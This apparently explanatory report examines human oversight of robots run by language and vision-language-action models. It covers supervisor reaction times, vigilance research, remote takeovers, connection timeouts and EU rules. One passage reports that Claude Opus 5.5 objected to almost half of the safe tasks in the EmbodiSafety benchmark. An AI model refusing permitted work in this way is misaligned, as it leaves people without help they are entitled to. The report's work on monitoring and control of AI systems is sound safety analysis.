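Developers then have to test each stop from the middle of the task. They can save the simulated robot's state at many points along the way, trigger a stop at each one, and keep recording well after the robot seems to have come to rest. Testing the five states in the table at ten moments each, with three pan weights and a person approaching from either of two directions, would give 300 combinations. If developers repeat each one ten times and none of the 3,000 stops fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about one in 1,000. That is far from the reliability engineers expect of a safety-rated stop, but the tests would probably reveal a policy that drops a bottle in 65% of attempts. Developers should repeat a smaller set of these tests on the real robot, with cold water in the pan.

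## What can a human supervisor see and do in time?

When a robot is new, a person watching it often has to trigger the stop. A human supervisor can notice dangers that nobody designed a sensor for, such as a toddler heading for the biscuit tin beside the robot. But people react slowly compared with how fast a robot arm moves, and they are bad at watching for very rare events. How much harm a supervisor can prevent depends on when the system involves them and what it shows them.

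### Four ways to involve a person

A developer can have a person approve every plan, approve only irreversible steps, watch the robot with an emergency stop button in hand, or wait until the robot signals for help.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can change | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every plan | A list of steps, usually with a still image, before the robot moves | Any step, or the whole plan | Unexpected movements, and people who arrive after the approval |
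| Approve irreversible steps | One step, while the robot waits | Whether that step goes ahead | Harm from steps that needed no approval |
| Watch with a stop in hand | The robot and the room | Whether the robot keeps moving | Fast accidents, dangers out of sight, and cases where stopping does harm |
| Answer calls | Whatever the robot sends with the call | Usually whether to continue, stop or try something else | Failures the robot didn't detect, and harm done before anyone answers |

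Someone who approves a plan before the robot moves can take as long as they like. A parent reading the plan for the kitchen table might notice that the knife rack is within a child's reach and choose a higher shelf. But a family that gives the robot 50 jobs a day, each with four steps, would have 200 steps to check, plus a new plan whenever a grasp fails. With that much to read, most people would soon approve plans without reading them.

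Asking only about irreversible steps cuts the number of questions. The security review described in AlphaGalileo's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026) similarly recommends reserving human oversight for critical decisions. A developer then has to define "critical", perhaps with a fixed list tied to tools and objects, such as lighting the hob, pouring hot liquid or handing someone a blade. Leaving the choice to the model would probably produce too many questions, since Claude Opus 5.5 objected to almost half of the safe single-image tasks in EmbodiSafety. But a list can't cover every ordinary step that goes wrong. For example, moving a mug is usually easy to undo, but the robot could spill coffee on someone.

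If a child walks in halfway through a movement that the robot classifies as normal, a supervisor can respond only if they are already watching. Watching is the most tiring form of supervision, and the supervisor's only remedy is to press the stop button. When a humanoid is carrying hot oil, pressing the button helps only if the robot can stop safely.

Answering calls takes the least work, so companies with many robots will probably prefer it. But the person answering starts without knowing what has happened, and many of the calls will be false alarms. A developer can also combine arrangements, for example by always requiring approval to use the hob and having someone watch the robot for its first few weeks.

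### How far the robot travels before a person stops it

Suppose a supervisor is looking straight at the robot with a thumb on the button, and needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger, decide and press. If the robot is moving at half a metre per second, it covers

0.5 m/s × 1.5 s = 0.75 m

before it even starts to brake. A humanoid that then slows down evenly over one second travels another 25 cm, for a total of one metre.

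The same calculation gives the maximum speed at which a supervisor could still help. If the hot mug is 25 cm from a child, the robot's hand has to be moving at less than 0.17 m/s, and slower still to leave room for braking. The calculation also helps explain why engineers often limit an industrial arm to 0.25 m/s when programming it at close range. At that speed, the arm covers 37.5 cm in 1.5 seconds, and an adult who expects it to move can usually step back.

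A supervisor can gain time by acting before the danger is close. Suppose a child three metres away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s while the robot approaches at 0.5 m/s, so that they will meet in two seconds. If the supervisor reacts as soon as the child appears and presses the button 1.5 seconds later, the robot has half a second to stop, which is enough for many robot arms but may be too little for a humanoid. A parent who hears the child in the hallway and stops the robot before the door opens has much more time. This foresight is the best reason to have a person watching, and reaction-time figures don't measure it.

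A person whose hands are busy may want to stop the robot by voice. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HATS* on a table with four robot arms. The operator drives two by moving a pair of matching control arms, and a language model plans the work of the other two. If an automatic arm is about to hit something, the operator can say "pause" or "stop". Software transcribes the speech, picks out the command and gives it priority over the plan.

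In collision tests, these interruptions worked 90% of the time, while every run without supervision failed. A speech-recognition error caused the only supervised failure. One failure at that rate implies about ten tests, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. Speech recognition would be harder in a noisy kitchen than in a laboratory. The developers kept a physical emergency stop as a last resort.

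Speech recognition adds 1.5 seconds to the time the operator needs to notice the danger and speak. The table includes an assumed 1.5 seconds of operator time for both the spoken stop and the button press.

| Situation | Total delay | Distance at 0.5 m/s before braking |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor presses a button | 1.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Attentive supervisor says "stop" (HATS) | 3 s | 1.5 m |
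| Supervisor first spends 5 s looking elsewhere, then presses | 6.5 s | 3.25 m |
| Person answers a call after 30 s | 30 s | 15 m |

The 15 metres in the last row is longer than any movement in a kitchen, so the movement will have ended, safely or otherwise, long before the person answers. A voice command suits problems that take several seconds to develop, such as an arm setting off towards the wrong object.

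In HATS, "stop" halts both automatic arms, sends them back to their starting positions and clears the rest of the plan. This is convenient when researchers are collecting data, but a frightened person whose sleeve is caught in a gripper will shout "stop", not "pause", and the arm may then pull the sleeve with it as it returns. On a household robot, "stop" should put it into the approved safe state for that moment, and returning to the start should need a separate command.

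### Why attention falls when failures are rare

All these figures hold only if the supervisor is attentive, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention to a dull display doesn't last. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

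Rare events are also easier to miss, even without a long shift. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

People also check a machine less if it has been working well, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught far fewer of that system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But the effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only job.

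None of these experiments involved robots, and a machine carrying a knife past a child holds people's attention better than a dial does. But a parent at home will usually be cooking or answering messages while the robot works. If the robot needs a person to stop it once every 500 hours, someone watching it for eight hours a day would have to step in about once every two months. As robots improve, people will need to stop them even less often, so supervisors may miss a larger share of the dangers that remain.

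Developers can counter this by staging some events so that they are less rare. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fake weapons among the real bags, which keeps staff alert and measures how many they miss. A robot company could have a robot occasionally head for a foam dummy at low speed and record how quickly the supervisor stops it. Without such tests, a low number of interventions is hard to interpret. If a company rewards supervisors for intervening less, the number may be low because they have stopped watching. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding help when the robot needs it can make the robot less safe.

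### One person and several robots

A supervisor who watches several robots can give each only part of their attention. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Google DeepMind trial of this arrangement. Over seven months, 53 robots recorded about 77,000 task attempts in four office buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once at peak. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

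A VLM described what each robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks. A language model was then prompted again to reject tasks that broke any of a list of rules, such as the rule against handling sharp objects. Each remaining task went to a simple picking program, the learned policy RT-2 or a person who drove the robot. Only this person checked whether the task made sense before the robot began. People drove the robots in 3,060 attempts, about 4% of the total, so no one had to approve the task beforehand in the other 96%.

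The developers also relied on physical measures. They removed unsafe objects from the rooms in advance. Each robot paused automatically if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and supervisors could switch it off with a physical button. Unless a barrier enclosed the workspace, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that prompting a model well and having it criticise its own plans can't guarantee safety.

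A supervisor can have five robots in sight but look at only one at a time. If they look at each for three seconds in turn, 12 seconds pass before they look at the first one again. At half a metre per second, a robot can travel six metres in that time. In practice, people look longest at whatever seems risky, and sudden movement at the edge of their vision can catch their attention. But AutoRT also had its supervisors drive robots, and someone steering one arm through a delicate task has little attention left for the other four robots. Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency under similar conditions.

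AutoRT's supervisors also had good reason to expect failures, because the picking program succeeded in 21% of its attempts and RT-2 in 4.7%. Supervisors of today's more reliable robots have less reason to keep watching, so AutoRT's ratio of one person to five robots is weak evidence that the same ratio would be safe now. The automatic force limit is the part of the design that applies best to newer robots, because it does not depend on anyone watching.

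### A plan in words leaves out the movement

A person doesn't need fast reactions to read a plan, but a plan such as "carry the mug to the sink" specifies only the result, not the movement. The arm could carry the mug low over the worktop or swing it across the table at the height of a child's face, and both movements would fit the plan. In the systems with a VLA, the VLA determines the movement after the person has approved the plan.

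A VLA may not even attempt the approved task. When Hou and colleagues changed the wording of familiar tasks to make the instructions faulty, π₀.₅ usually carried out the original task. A supervisor can't tell from reading a sensible instruction whether the VLA will follow it.

Even a precise plan may not show a supervisor whether a movement will succeed. In HATS, the planner specifies which arm to move, the type of movement and the target coordinates for each step, and a person can read this in advance. But Lin and colleagues found that the same command could succeed one time and fail the next, depending on the arm's starting position. The software that calculates the joint angles sometimes chose an awkward posture, and the arm stuttered or never reached its target. This kind of instability accounted for 65% of the 20 failures they analysed. The cheap arms were probably partly responsible,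 and the researchers expect better ones to have fewer such problems.

A developer can show the supervisor the path as well as the words, for example by drawing it over the camera image. This works well if the software plans the whole path before the arm moves, but a VLA plans only one action chunk at a time. With the 1.6-second chunks used in CLIFT, a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react to the preview would have a tenth of a second to spare. If the robot waited for approval of each chunk, the supervisor would have to make 37 decisions per minute of movement.

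Having the supervisor approve limits along with the plan is more practical. The request could be "carry the mug to the sink at no more than 0.2 m/s, without leaving the space above the worktop". The supervisor can judge whether those limits are sensible without predicting the path, and a motion filter can enforce them while the arm moves. The supervisor still has to think of the right limits, and the robot still needs its separate sensor to detect people who come in later.

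### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Cutting the power to a humanoid would often not leave it in a safe state.

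Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of these rules, to avoid an overlap with the EU's separate law on machines. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 will therefore affect robots that count as machinery only through the requirements the Commission writes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* states that the effectiveness of the whole change will depend on the exact content of those requirements. Until they arrive, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI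 Act to show that their high-risk AI meets the machinery law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

### What the Machinery Regulation allows a supervisor to do

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and limits what remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machinery may do. They may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while its protective devices are working and they can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras.

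The machine has to send the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and alert them to any danger that needs their intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is switched off. The control system must also carry out the safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order. For example, if a supervisor sends the kitchen robot to a corner, the robot still has to detect and avoid a child on the way.

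Under the regulation, the supervisor is thus an addition to the machine's own protection. This fits the reaction-time figures, since a robot that depended on a person for its safety functions would often react too late. The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, which a company could hardly do if someone had to watch the robot all day.

The regulation sets no response time for a supervisor and no maximum number of machines per person. It allows a supervisor to start a machine, but for robots with learned controllers, it is unclear whether that includes approving or editing an orchestrating model's plan, for example by changing "use the blue mug" to "use the white mug". A strict reading would rule out editing, because that does more than start, stop or secure the robot. Yet correcting a bad plan before the robot moves is one of the most useful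 things a supervisor can do.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within a defined task and movement space. An engineer can define the space with a workspace limit, but defining the task is harder for a robot that accepts any sentence, because "household chores" excludes very little. Where relevant, these machines must also be designed to give operators an understandable explanation of what they are going to do and why. An orchestrating model can easily produce such an explanation, but the regulation doesn't specify how closely the VLA's movement has to match it.

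It is also unclear whether a VLA counts as "self-evolving" if its developer stops training it before delivery. This matters because machine-learning components with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions must go through a stricter assessment procedure. AI software that detects people and stops a humanoid might or might not be subject to that procedure. The European Parliament also voted to narrow the AI Act's definition of a "safety component", so an orchestrating model that only plans chores may not count as one.

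Some robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and lawmakers did not say whether a humanoid that clears tables is an appliance. It also excludes machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. The AI Act has a similar exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A trial like AutoRT's, among people in working offices, would very likely count as such a test.

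The limits on remote supervisors don't apply to everyone who controls a robot from a distance. Under the Machinery Regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is a "driver", and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control.

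## Can a remote operator take over when the model fails?

If a supervisor stops the kitchen robot because a drawer has jammed, someone still has to free the drawer. When nobody is at home, a remote operator can do this by driving the robot's arm from another building. A company might also hope that this operator could step in when the robot is about to hurt someone. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on how quickly the operator can take over.

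### How teleoperation works

Cameras on the robot, and sometimes around the room, send images to the operator's screen or headset. The operator moves a control device, and software converts the movement into commands for the robot. The device may be a gamepad, a pair of small control arms with the same joints as the robot's, or gloves that record the position of each finger.

The software usually does more than copy the operator's hand movements. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial system in which the operator holds a stylus attached to a small motorised arm. The software reads the stylus's position and angle, averages recent readings to remove hand tremor, and converts the result into a target for the robot's tool. The low-level controller moves the tool towards the target but lets it give way if it meets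 resistance. Motors in the stylus arm push back on the operator's hand, based on the gap between where the tool should be and where it is.

Images and commands both take time to travel. With a delay of 125 milliseconds each way, the operator sees where the arm was an eighth of a second ago, and a correction takes another eighth of a second to arrive. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second covers 12.5 cm in that quarter of a second, even if the operator reacts instantly. Operators can compensate by moving more slowly. In simulated trials, *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) found that longer delays mainly made successful attempts slower.

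Many systems also give the operator little or no sense of touch. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues asked experienced operators to take a pen out of a holder, uncap it and lay it on a sheet of paper. The operators needed an average of 7 seconds with their own hands and 52 seconds when controlling two robot arms in virtual reality.

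### Driving and advising

A remote operator can also advise the robot, which then makes the movement itself. For road vehicles, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver drives the vehicle and has to monitor it continuously. A remote assistant may help plan the driving, but the vehicle still does it.

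An adviser to the kitchen robot might choose between two bowls, as in KnowNo, or click on the handle it should pull. A half-second delay hardly matters for such a choice, and the adviser doesn't need to be good at steering an arm. But advice helps only if the robot can follow it. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to fetch a peeler. Its policy delivered a knife, even after a VLM reworded the instruction. The VLM then guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the policy, which completed the task. A human adviser would have had the same trouble with that policy, and would also have had to steer the gripper directly.

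Some interfaces offer both autonomous and manual control. With *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue robots, the operator can tell the robot to point its arm at an object and then do the delicate part with a gamepad.

Software can also mix the operator's commands with the model's. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined a gamepad with the VLA π₀.₅ in this way:

executed movement = α × VLA's movement + (1 − α) × operator's movement

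When the operator isn't touching the stick, α is 1 and the VLA has full control. The researchers tried three rules for setting α when the operator moves the stick. Full takeover sets it to 0, and equal blending sets it to 0.5. The third rule calculates α from how well the operator's direction agrees with the VLA's, and gives the operator almost all the control when the two are opposite.

Equal blending would be a poor choice in an emergency. If the VLA moves the arm towards a person at 0.4 m/s and the operator pulls it away at 0.4 m/s, the two commands cancel and the arm stays still. In simulation, equal blending succeeded in 44% of attempts, the same as teleoperation without the VLA. The researchers think it did badly because one task required the operator to push against the VLA for a long time.

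### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a VLA is pulling on the jammed drawer and a remote operator has to take over.

1. A force sensor, a failure detector or a person notices that the drawer isn't moving.
2. The software discards the rest of the action chunk and holds the robot in a safe waiting posture.
3. It alerts an operator, who may be busy with something else.
4. The operator works out what the robot was doing, what it is holding and who is nearby.
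5. The operator or the software aligns the control device with the robot's current pose.
6. The software blocks the VLA's commands and lets the operator's commands through.
7. When the drawer is open, the operator returns control to the VLA.

*HELP* (2026), a system for large-scale robot training, builds several of these steps into its software. When a takeover signal arrives, the robot's software deletes the old actions and goes into standby. The operator gets control only when the data from the virtual-reality equipment are synchronized with the robot. A separate state locks the robot while a worker rearranges the objects in front of it, so neither the model nor the remote operator can move the arm onto the worker's hands.

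Aligning the controls is easy to overlook, but a mistake here can cause an accident by itself. Imagine a five-fingered robot hand holding a drill while the operator's own hand rests open on a desk. If the software starts copying the operator's hand, the robot's fingers open and the drill falls. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a "gesture jump". Their method, HandITL, avoids it by copying only the changes since the takeover:

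robot's finger position = its position at the takeover + the operator's finger movement since then

One test compared HandITL with direct copying of the operator's finger positions, using a drill and a bread clip, with three takeovers in each of ten trials per tool. Direct copying often made the robot drop the tool or let go of the drill's trigger. With HandITL, the sudden change in the command was 99.8% smaller for the clip and about 99% smaller for the drill, and the robot kept its grasp in nearly every takeover. The drawback is that the operator's fingers no longer match the robot's exactly. In a separate test, operators managed to press the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 attempts with HandITL and in all 10 with direct copying.

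The system also needs a rule for when control passes between the operator and the model. In SAPS, the operator takes over by moving the gamepad stick, and the VLA resumes as soon as the stick is still. This makes small corrections quick, but an enabling device does the opposite and stops the robot when a person lets go. An operator who dropped the gamepad in alarm would give control back to the model that caused the problem. If a takeover is meant to protect people, the robot should stop when the operator lets go and stay still until the operator gives a separate, deliberate command for the VLA to resume.

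TEAR uses a small neural network on the robot to decide when to switch control, based on camera images, joint positions and connection quality. In ten recorded simulation runs, the network predicted only two of the seven control switches an expert had made, so it can't be the only way to summon an operator.

Returning control to the VLA also needs care, because the scene has changed while the VLA was inactive. The system in *Body and Soul* keeps hold of any object in the gripper, repeats the instruction for the current stage and checks for progress after a few new movements. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes VIM, a model that infers the operator's goal from the camera images so that the VLA can finish the job. VIM took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per request, while two general GPT models took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. Many of the movements last only a few seconds, so a slow answer may describe something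 the operator has already done.

### The time condition

Like any other safeguard, a takeover prevents harm only if it is finished in time, but it has more steps than most:

time to detect + hold + alert + understand + align + transfer + make the correction < time until harm.

Few researchers have measured these times, but Pagliara and colleagues measured the delay between stopping a robot and driving it, using an industrial arm that tightens the bolt on a pipe clamp. They designed the system for places such as fusion research plants, where radiation can keep people out.

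The robot followed planned paths and did not run a VLA. The researchers supplied the bolt's position because they had not built the vision system that would normally find it. The job had six steps: approach the bolt, locate it, fit a socket over it, tighten it, loosen the socket and withdraw. After each step, the operator checked the result and decided whether to continue, repeat the step or take manual control.

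The researchers then created three kinds of fault. In one test, the socket was out of line with the bolt. With a stiff controller, the robot pressed with an average peak force of 163 newtons and triggered a safety stop in all 20 attempts. With a controller that yields on contact, the average peak fell to 50 newtons, and none of another 20 attempts triggered a stop. The low-level controller provided this protection without an operator.

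In another test, the robot received a bolt position that was 4.3 cm wrong. The operator noticed the error on camera while the arm was moving, stopped the arm, took control and fitted the socket. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

In the last test, the operator had to tighten the bolt by moving the whole arm, as if the motor that turns the socket had failed. The arm couldn't turn far enough in one go, so the operator had to fit the socket, turn it and refit it several times. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. In the other attempt, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice.

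The operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take manual control after the robot had stopped. Pagliara and colleagues say that aligning the stylus and the socket automatically would shorten this delay, but the extra hardware could also fail.

The conditions were favourable. One experienced, trained operator made all 20 attempts on the same day, over a local network with very little delay. The operator was already watching the robot, so the 3 to 10 seconds include no time for noticing the fault or answering a call. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate even for this operator could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The failed attempt is worrying for a home, because the operator missed the collision even though the interface displayed the arm's whole posture. An operator concentrating on the gripper could just as easily miss the arm's elbow swinging towards a child.

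### Two cases

The table compares two cases. In the first, a person will step into a moving arm's path in one second. A sensor detects them in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3, and a remote operator is already watching. In the second, the robot has stopped pulling on the jammed drawer and is standing still, and the operator has to be called. The handover time comes from the bolting study, and the other values are assumed.

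| | Person in the arm's path | Jammed drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| Stop or hold | 0.3 s | already still |
| Alert an operator | already watching | 30 s |
| Understand the scene | already watching | 15 s |
| Align and transfer | 3–10 s | 3–10 s |
| Total before the operator can move the robot | 3.4–10.4 s | 58–65 s |
| Time until harm | 1 s | many minutes |

In the first case, the operator gets control at least 2.4 seconds too late. The sensor and brakes prevent the collision after 0.4 seconds, and if they fail, the operator can't prevent it. An operator with a thumb already on a gamepad wouldn't have to align anything, but would still need about 1.5 seconds to react.

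The stuck drawer can wait for an operator, who might see that the handle of a ladle is caught on the frame, push the drawer back in and work the ladle loose. This could take much longer than the handover. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of remote-controlled bolting at JET, a fusion experiment in England, where individual problems delayed the work by between 12 seconds and more than 10 minutes. Small misalignments caused most of these delays. The robot's protective stop has to keep working throughout, because a child may walk into the kitchen while the operator is looking at the ladle.

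Whether a remote operator can take over in time depends on whether the robot can hold still safely. If it can, only detecting the failure and stopping the robot have to happen before harm occurs, and the operator can take as long as the robot can safely wait. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their October 2026 survey. They write that human takeover complements physical safety mechanisms rather than replacing them, and that it requires a defined way to transfer control and a limit on how long the transfer can take. They add that the robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if this limit is longer than the time available.

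### Taking over from a VLA

Tests with learned policies show that takeovers can rescue many tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model (VLA) on placing toy ducks on a plate with a real arm. They ran ten attempts each with the VLA alone, a remote operator alone, and the two sharing control, with TEAR deciding who had it. The VLA succeeded in 5 attempts, the operator in all 10, and the two together in 9. When they shared control, the operator controlled the arm only 27.4% of the time on average. But successful attempts took 64 seconds with TEAR and 28 seconds with the operator alone, and people had to switch control by hand four times.

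Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with people with varying experience of robots. After three minutes of practice, thirteen of them used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam.

| Who controlled the arm | Successful attempts | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% |
| VLA, with equal blending when the person steers | 64.3% | 45% |
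| VLA, with full takeover when the person steers | 77.4% | 44% |

The combination did far better than either the person or the VLA alone. People could steer the arm out of a bad position, and the VLA could then often finish the task. Participants also found the work less demanding, rating it 36 out of 100 with full takeover and 54 when they controlled the arm the whole time. Someone with a short introduction to the controls can therefore help, though the VLA was so poor at these tasks that there was plenty to improve. The 34.5% should concern any company that plans to have untrained staff, or the robot's owner, do the whole job by remote control.

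Neither study shows how quickly an operator could be called in and take over when a VLA fails. Participants in SAPS held the gamepad and watched the arm throughout, so they didn't need to be called in or catch up on what had happened. Zhang and colleagues didn't report handover times.

ThriftyDAgger, a method described by Gao and colleagues, was tested on a task closer to a real job. Ten people played a memory card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. The software alerted them when a robot was in an unfamiliar situation or seemed likely to fail. It resumed control when the robot's proposed movement matched the person's and the estimated risk had fallen. The robots completed more tasks than with the next-best method, and the people did better at their game. However, as with *SAFE*, the software estimated the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone.

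### What corrections teach

The best argument for remote operators is that they can deal with situations that no developer foresaw. A VLA may have no training example of a ladle stuck in a drawer, but most adults have dealt with one. Without an operator, the robot would still be stuck at the drawer when the family came home, and the table wouldn't be cleared. Each rescue also produces a recording of how to handle the situation, which developers can use to train the model.

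In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a VLA learns from such recordings. They let π₀.₅ fail at simulated household tasks and marked roughly when each failure began. A person then took over from ten different moments around the start of each failure. The simulator restored the scene exactly each time, so the person did not have to take over under time pressure. The person completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, and half of the recoveries used for the dataset took less than 15.9 seconds.

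The researchers trained copies of the VLA on different recordings for the same number of steps. They tested each copy on new failures and from normal starting positions.

| Training data | Recovered from a failure | Succeeded from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| More of the original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% |

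(The recovery figures cover the three easier of five difficulty levels, and the others cover all five.)

Training on the recoveries more than doubled the VLA's ability to recover, but it also made the VLA much worse at ordinary attempts. This was partly because the person had used a slow control device, so the VLA learned to move slowly too and many attempts ran out of time. Mixing in the original demonstrations reduced the damage, but hardly helped under a stricter time limit. Adding recordings of the failures themselves did not clearly improve recovery. A robot trained only on its operators' recoveries could therefore need an operator to take over more often.

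These results come from one VLA, one operator and a simulator, and other recordings may work better. In the HandITL study, Li and colleagues added one hour of corrections to 20 hours of demonstrations. On three long tasks with real robot hands, the resulting VLA scored 19% higher on average than one trained with extra teleoperation data. They had recorded all of each attempt, including the parts where the VLA was in control, which may be why it didn't lose its ordinary skills. It generally learned more from small corrections than from full takeovers. The researchers caution that recordings of interventions can include clumsy or panicked movements, which a VLA may learn along with the good ones.

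### Operators make mistakes too

The self-collision in the bolting study was not a fluke, because teleoperation makes people slower and clumsier than they are with their own hands. Zhou and colleagues showed this by comparing five ways of doing ten tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, with 40 attempts at each task.

| How the person worked | Successes in 400 attempts | Average time per task |
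|---|---|---|
| Own hands | 397 | 14 s |
| Virtual reality | 309 | 147 s |
| Control arms without force feedback | 328 | 109 s |
| Control arms with force feedback | 360 | 99 s |
| Control arms with failure-aware guidance | 394 | 84 s |

Between 10% and 23% of the remote attempts failed when operators had no assistance from a learned model. Most of these failures would only be annoying, but an operator who spills water while pouring remotely could also spill hot oil.

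Failure-aware guidance, the method in the last row, warns the operator through the control arms. The researchers recorded about 500 teleoperated attempts and labelled every moment of each attempt +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. A neural network trained on these labels scores how likely the operator's current movement is to lead to success. It is trained to give low scores to movements unlike those in the recordings, which it might otherwise overrate. A second network suggests a better movement.

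When the score is low, motors in the control arm pull the operator's hand towards the suggestion:

guidance torque = K × (suggested velocity − operator's velocity) − D × operator's velocity

The stiffness K increases as the score falls, so a risky movement feels stiff and a good one feels almost free. The constant D damps the motion. The software limits the torque, and the operator can always push through the resistance.

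The results are impressive, but they come from the same ten tasks the network trained on. Remote operators are most valuable when something happens that isn't in any recording. The right movement may then be unfamiliar too, and the guidance could resist it. The labels also reflect only whether the task succeeded, not whether anyone was in danger.

The operator's commands should therefore be subject to the same speed caps, force limits and person sensors as the VLA's. The motion filter by Brunke and colleagues already works this way, as does the controller in the bolting study. If a limit blocks a movement the operator needs for the rescue, sending somebody to free the drawer by hand is safer than switching the limit off during the takeover.

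## What happens when the connection drops or many robots need help at once?

A remote operator can free the jammed drawer only if the connection works and the operator isn't busy with another robot. Both conditions can fail at once, because a power cut that switches off a family's internet router may also give hundreds of robots a reason to call for help. Developers therefore have to plan for failures of the remote help as well as the model.

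### Four faults in a connection

Images and commands travel as packets, small blocks of data that the network sends separately. Operators can compensate for a steady delay in the packets' arrival but find it harder to adapt to jitter, which is variation in that delay. If one image takes 50 milliseconds to arrive and the next takes 200, the arm on the screen seems to pause and then jump. Software can smooth the picture by holding back every image until it is 200 milliseconds old, but then the operator always has the longest delay.

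The effect of a lost packet depends on the command it carried. If each command gives a target position, the next one makes up for the loss. If each command means "one centimetre further", the arm ends up a centimetre short for every lost packet. Speed commands are the most dangerous, because a robot that misses the command to stop keeps moving at the last speed it received.

When the connection drops completely, the robot receives nothing. For the first fraction of a second, its software can't distinguish this from an operator holding still.

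### Heartbeats and timeouts

The usual solution is for the operator's software to send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, even when the operator isn't moving. (Google uses the same word for the program that prompts ER 2 with new images.) Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the connection as lost. A shorter timeout stops the robot sooner but causes more false alarms. The passive stop on a wireless control unit works the same way and involves the same tradeoff.

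Suppose the software sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds, the network loses 1% of them at random, and the robot's hand is moving at half a metre per second.

| Timeout | Heartbeats lost in a row | Distance before the robot reacts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 2 | 5 cm | about 7 an hour |
| 0.15 s | 3 | 7.5 cm | one every 14 hours |
| 0.20 s | 4 | 10 cm | one every 1,400 hours |

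Real networks do worse than this because they tend to lose packets in bursts, for example when the robot walks behind a refrigerator. Developers should measure the losses in real homes before choosing a timeout.

A heartbeat from the operator shows only that messages are getting through in one direction. The operator may be steering by a frozen picture even though every command arrives on time. To detect this, the robot can number its images, and the operator's software can send back the number of the image on the screen. If that image is too old, the robot stops. When a blocked connection clears, several seconds of commands may arrive together, and the robot should use the image numbers to identify and discard the late ones.

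Once the timeout expires, the robot has to stop. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require this of remotely driven machines. An arm that was pulling on a drawer can hold still, but a humanoid carrying hot oil needs the stop approved for its current state. The program that chooses this stop has to run on the robot, since a model in the cloud may be unreachable too.

Long outages need a second timer, because a humanoid can hold a pan level for a few minutes but not until its battery runs out. After two minutes without contact, for instance, it could put the pan down on a surface it has already found to be clear, and then kneel.

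### Continuing without the operator

A robot can also finish the operator's movement by itself. In *Prompt2Auto*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot arm that drew on a whiteboard, as a simple substitute for remote surgery. The operator drew a treble clef by remote control, and the software learned the movement from this one example. The researchers then cut the connection while the operator was drawing a second clef beside the first, and the arm completed it, allowing for its different size and angle.

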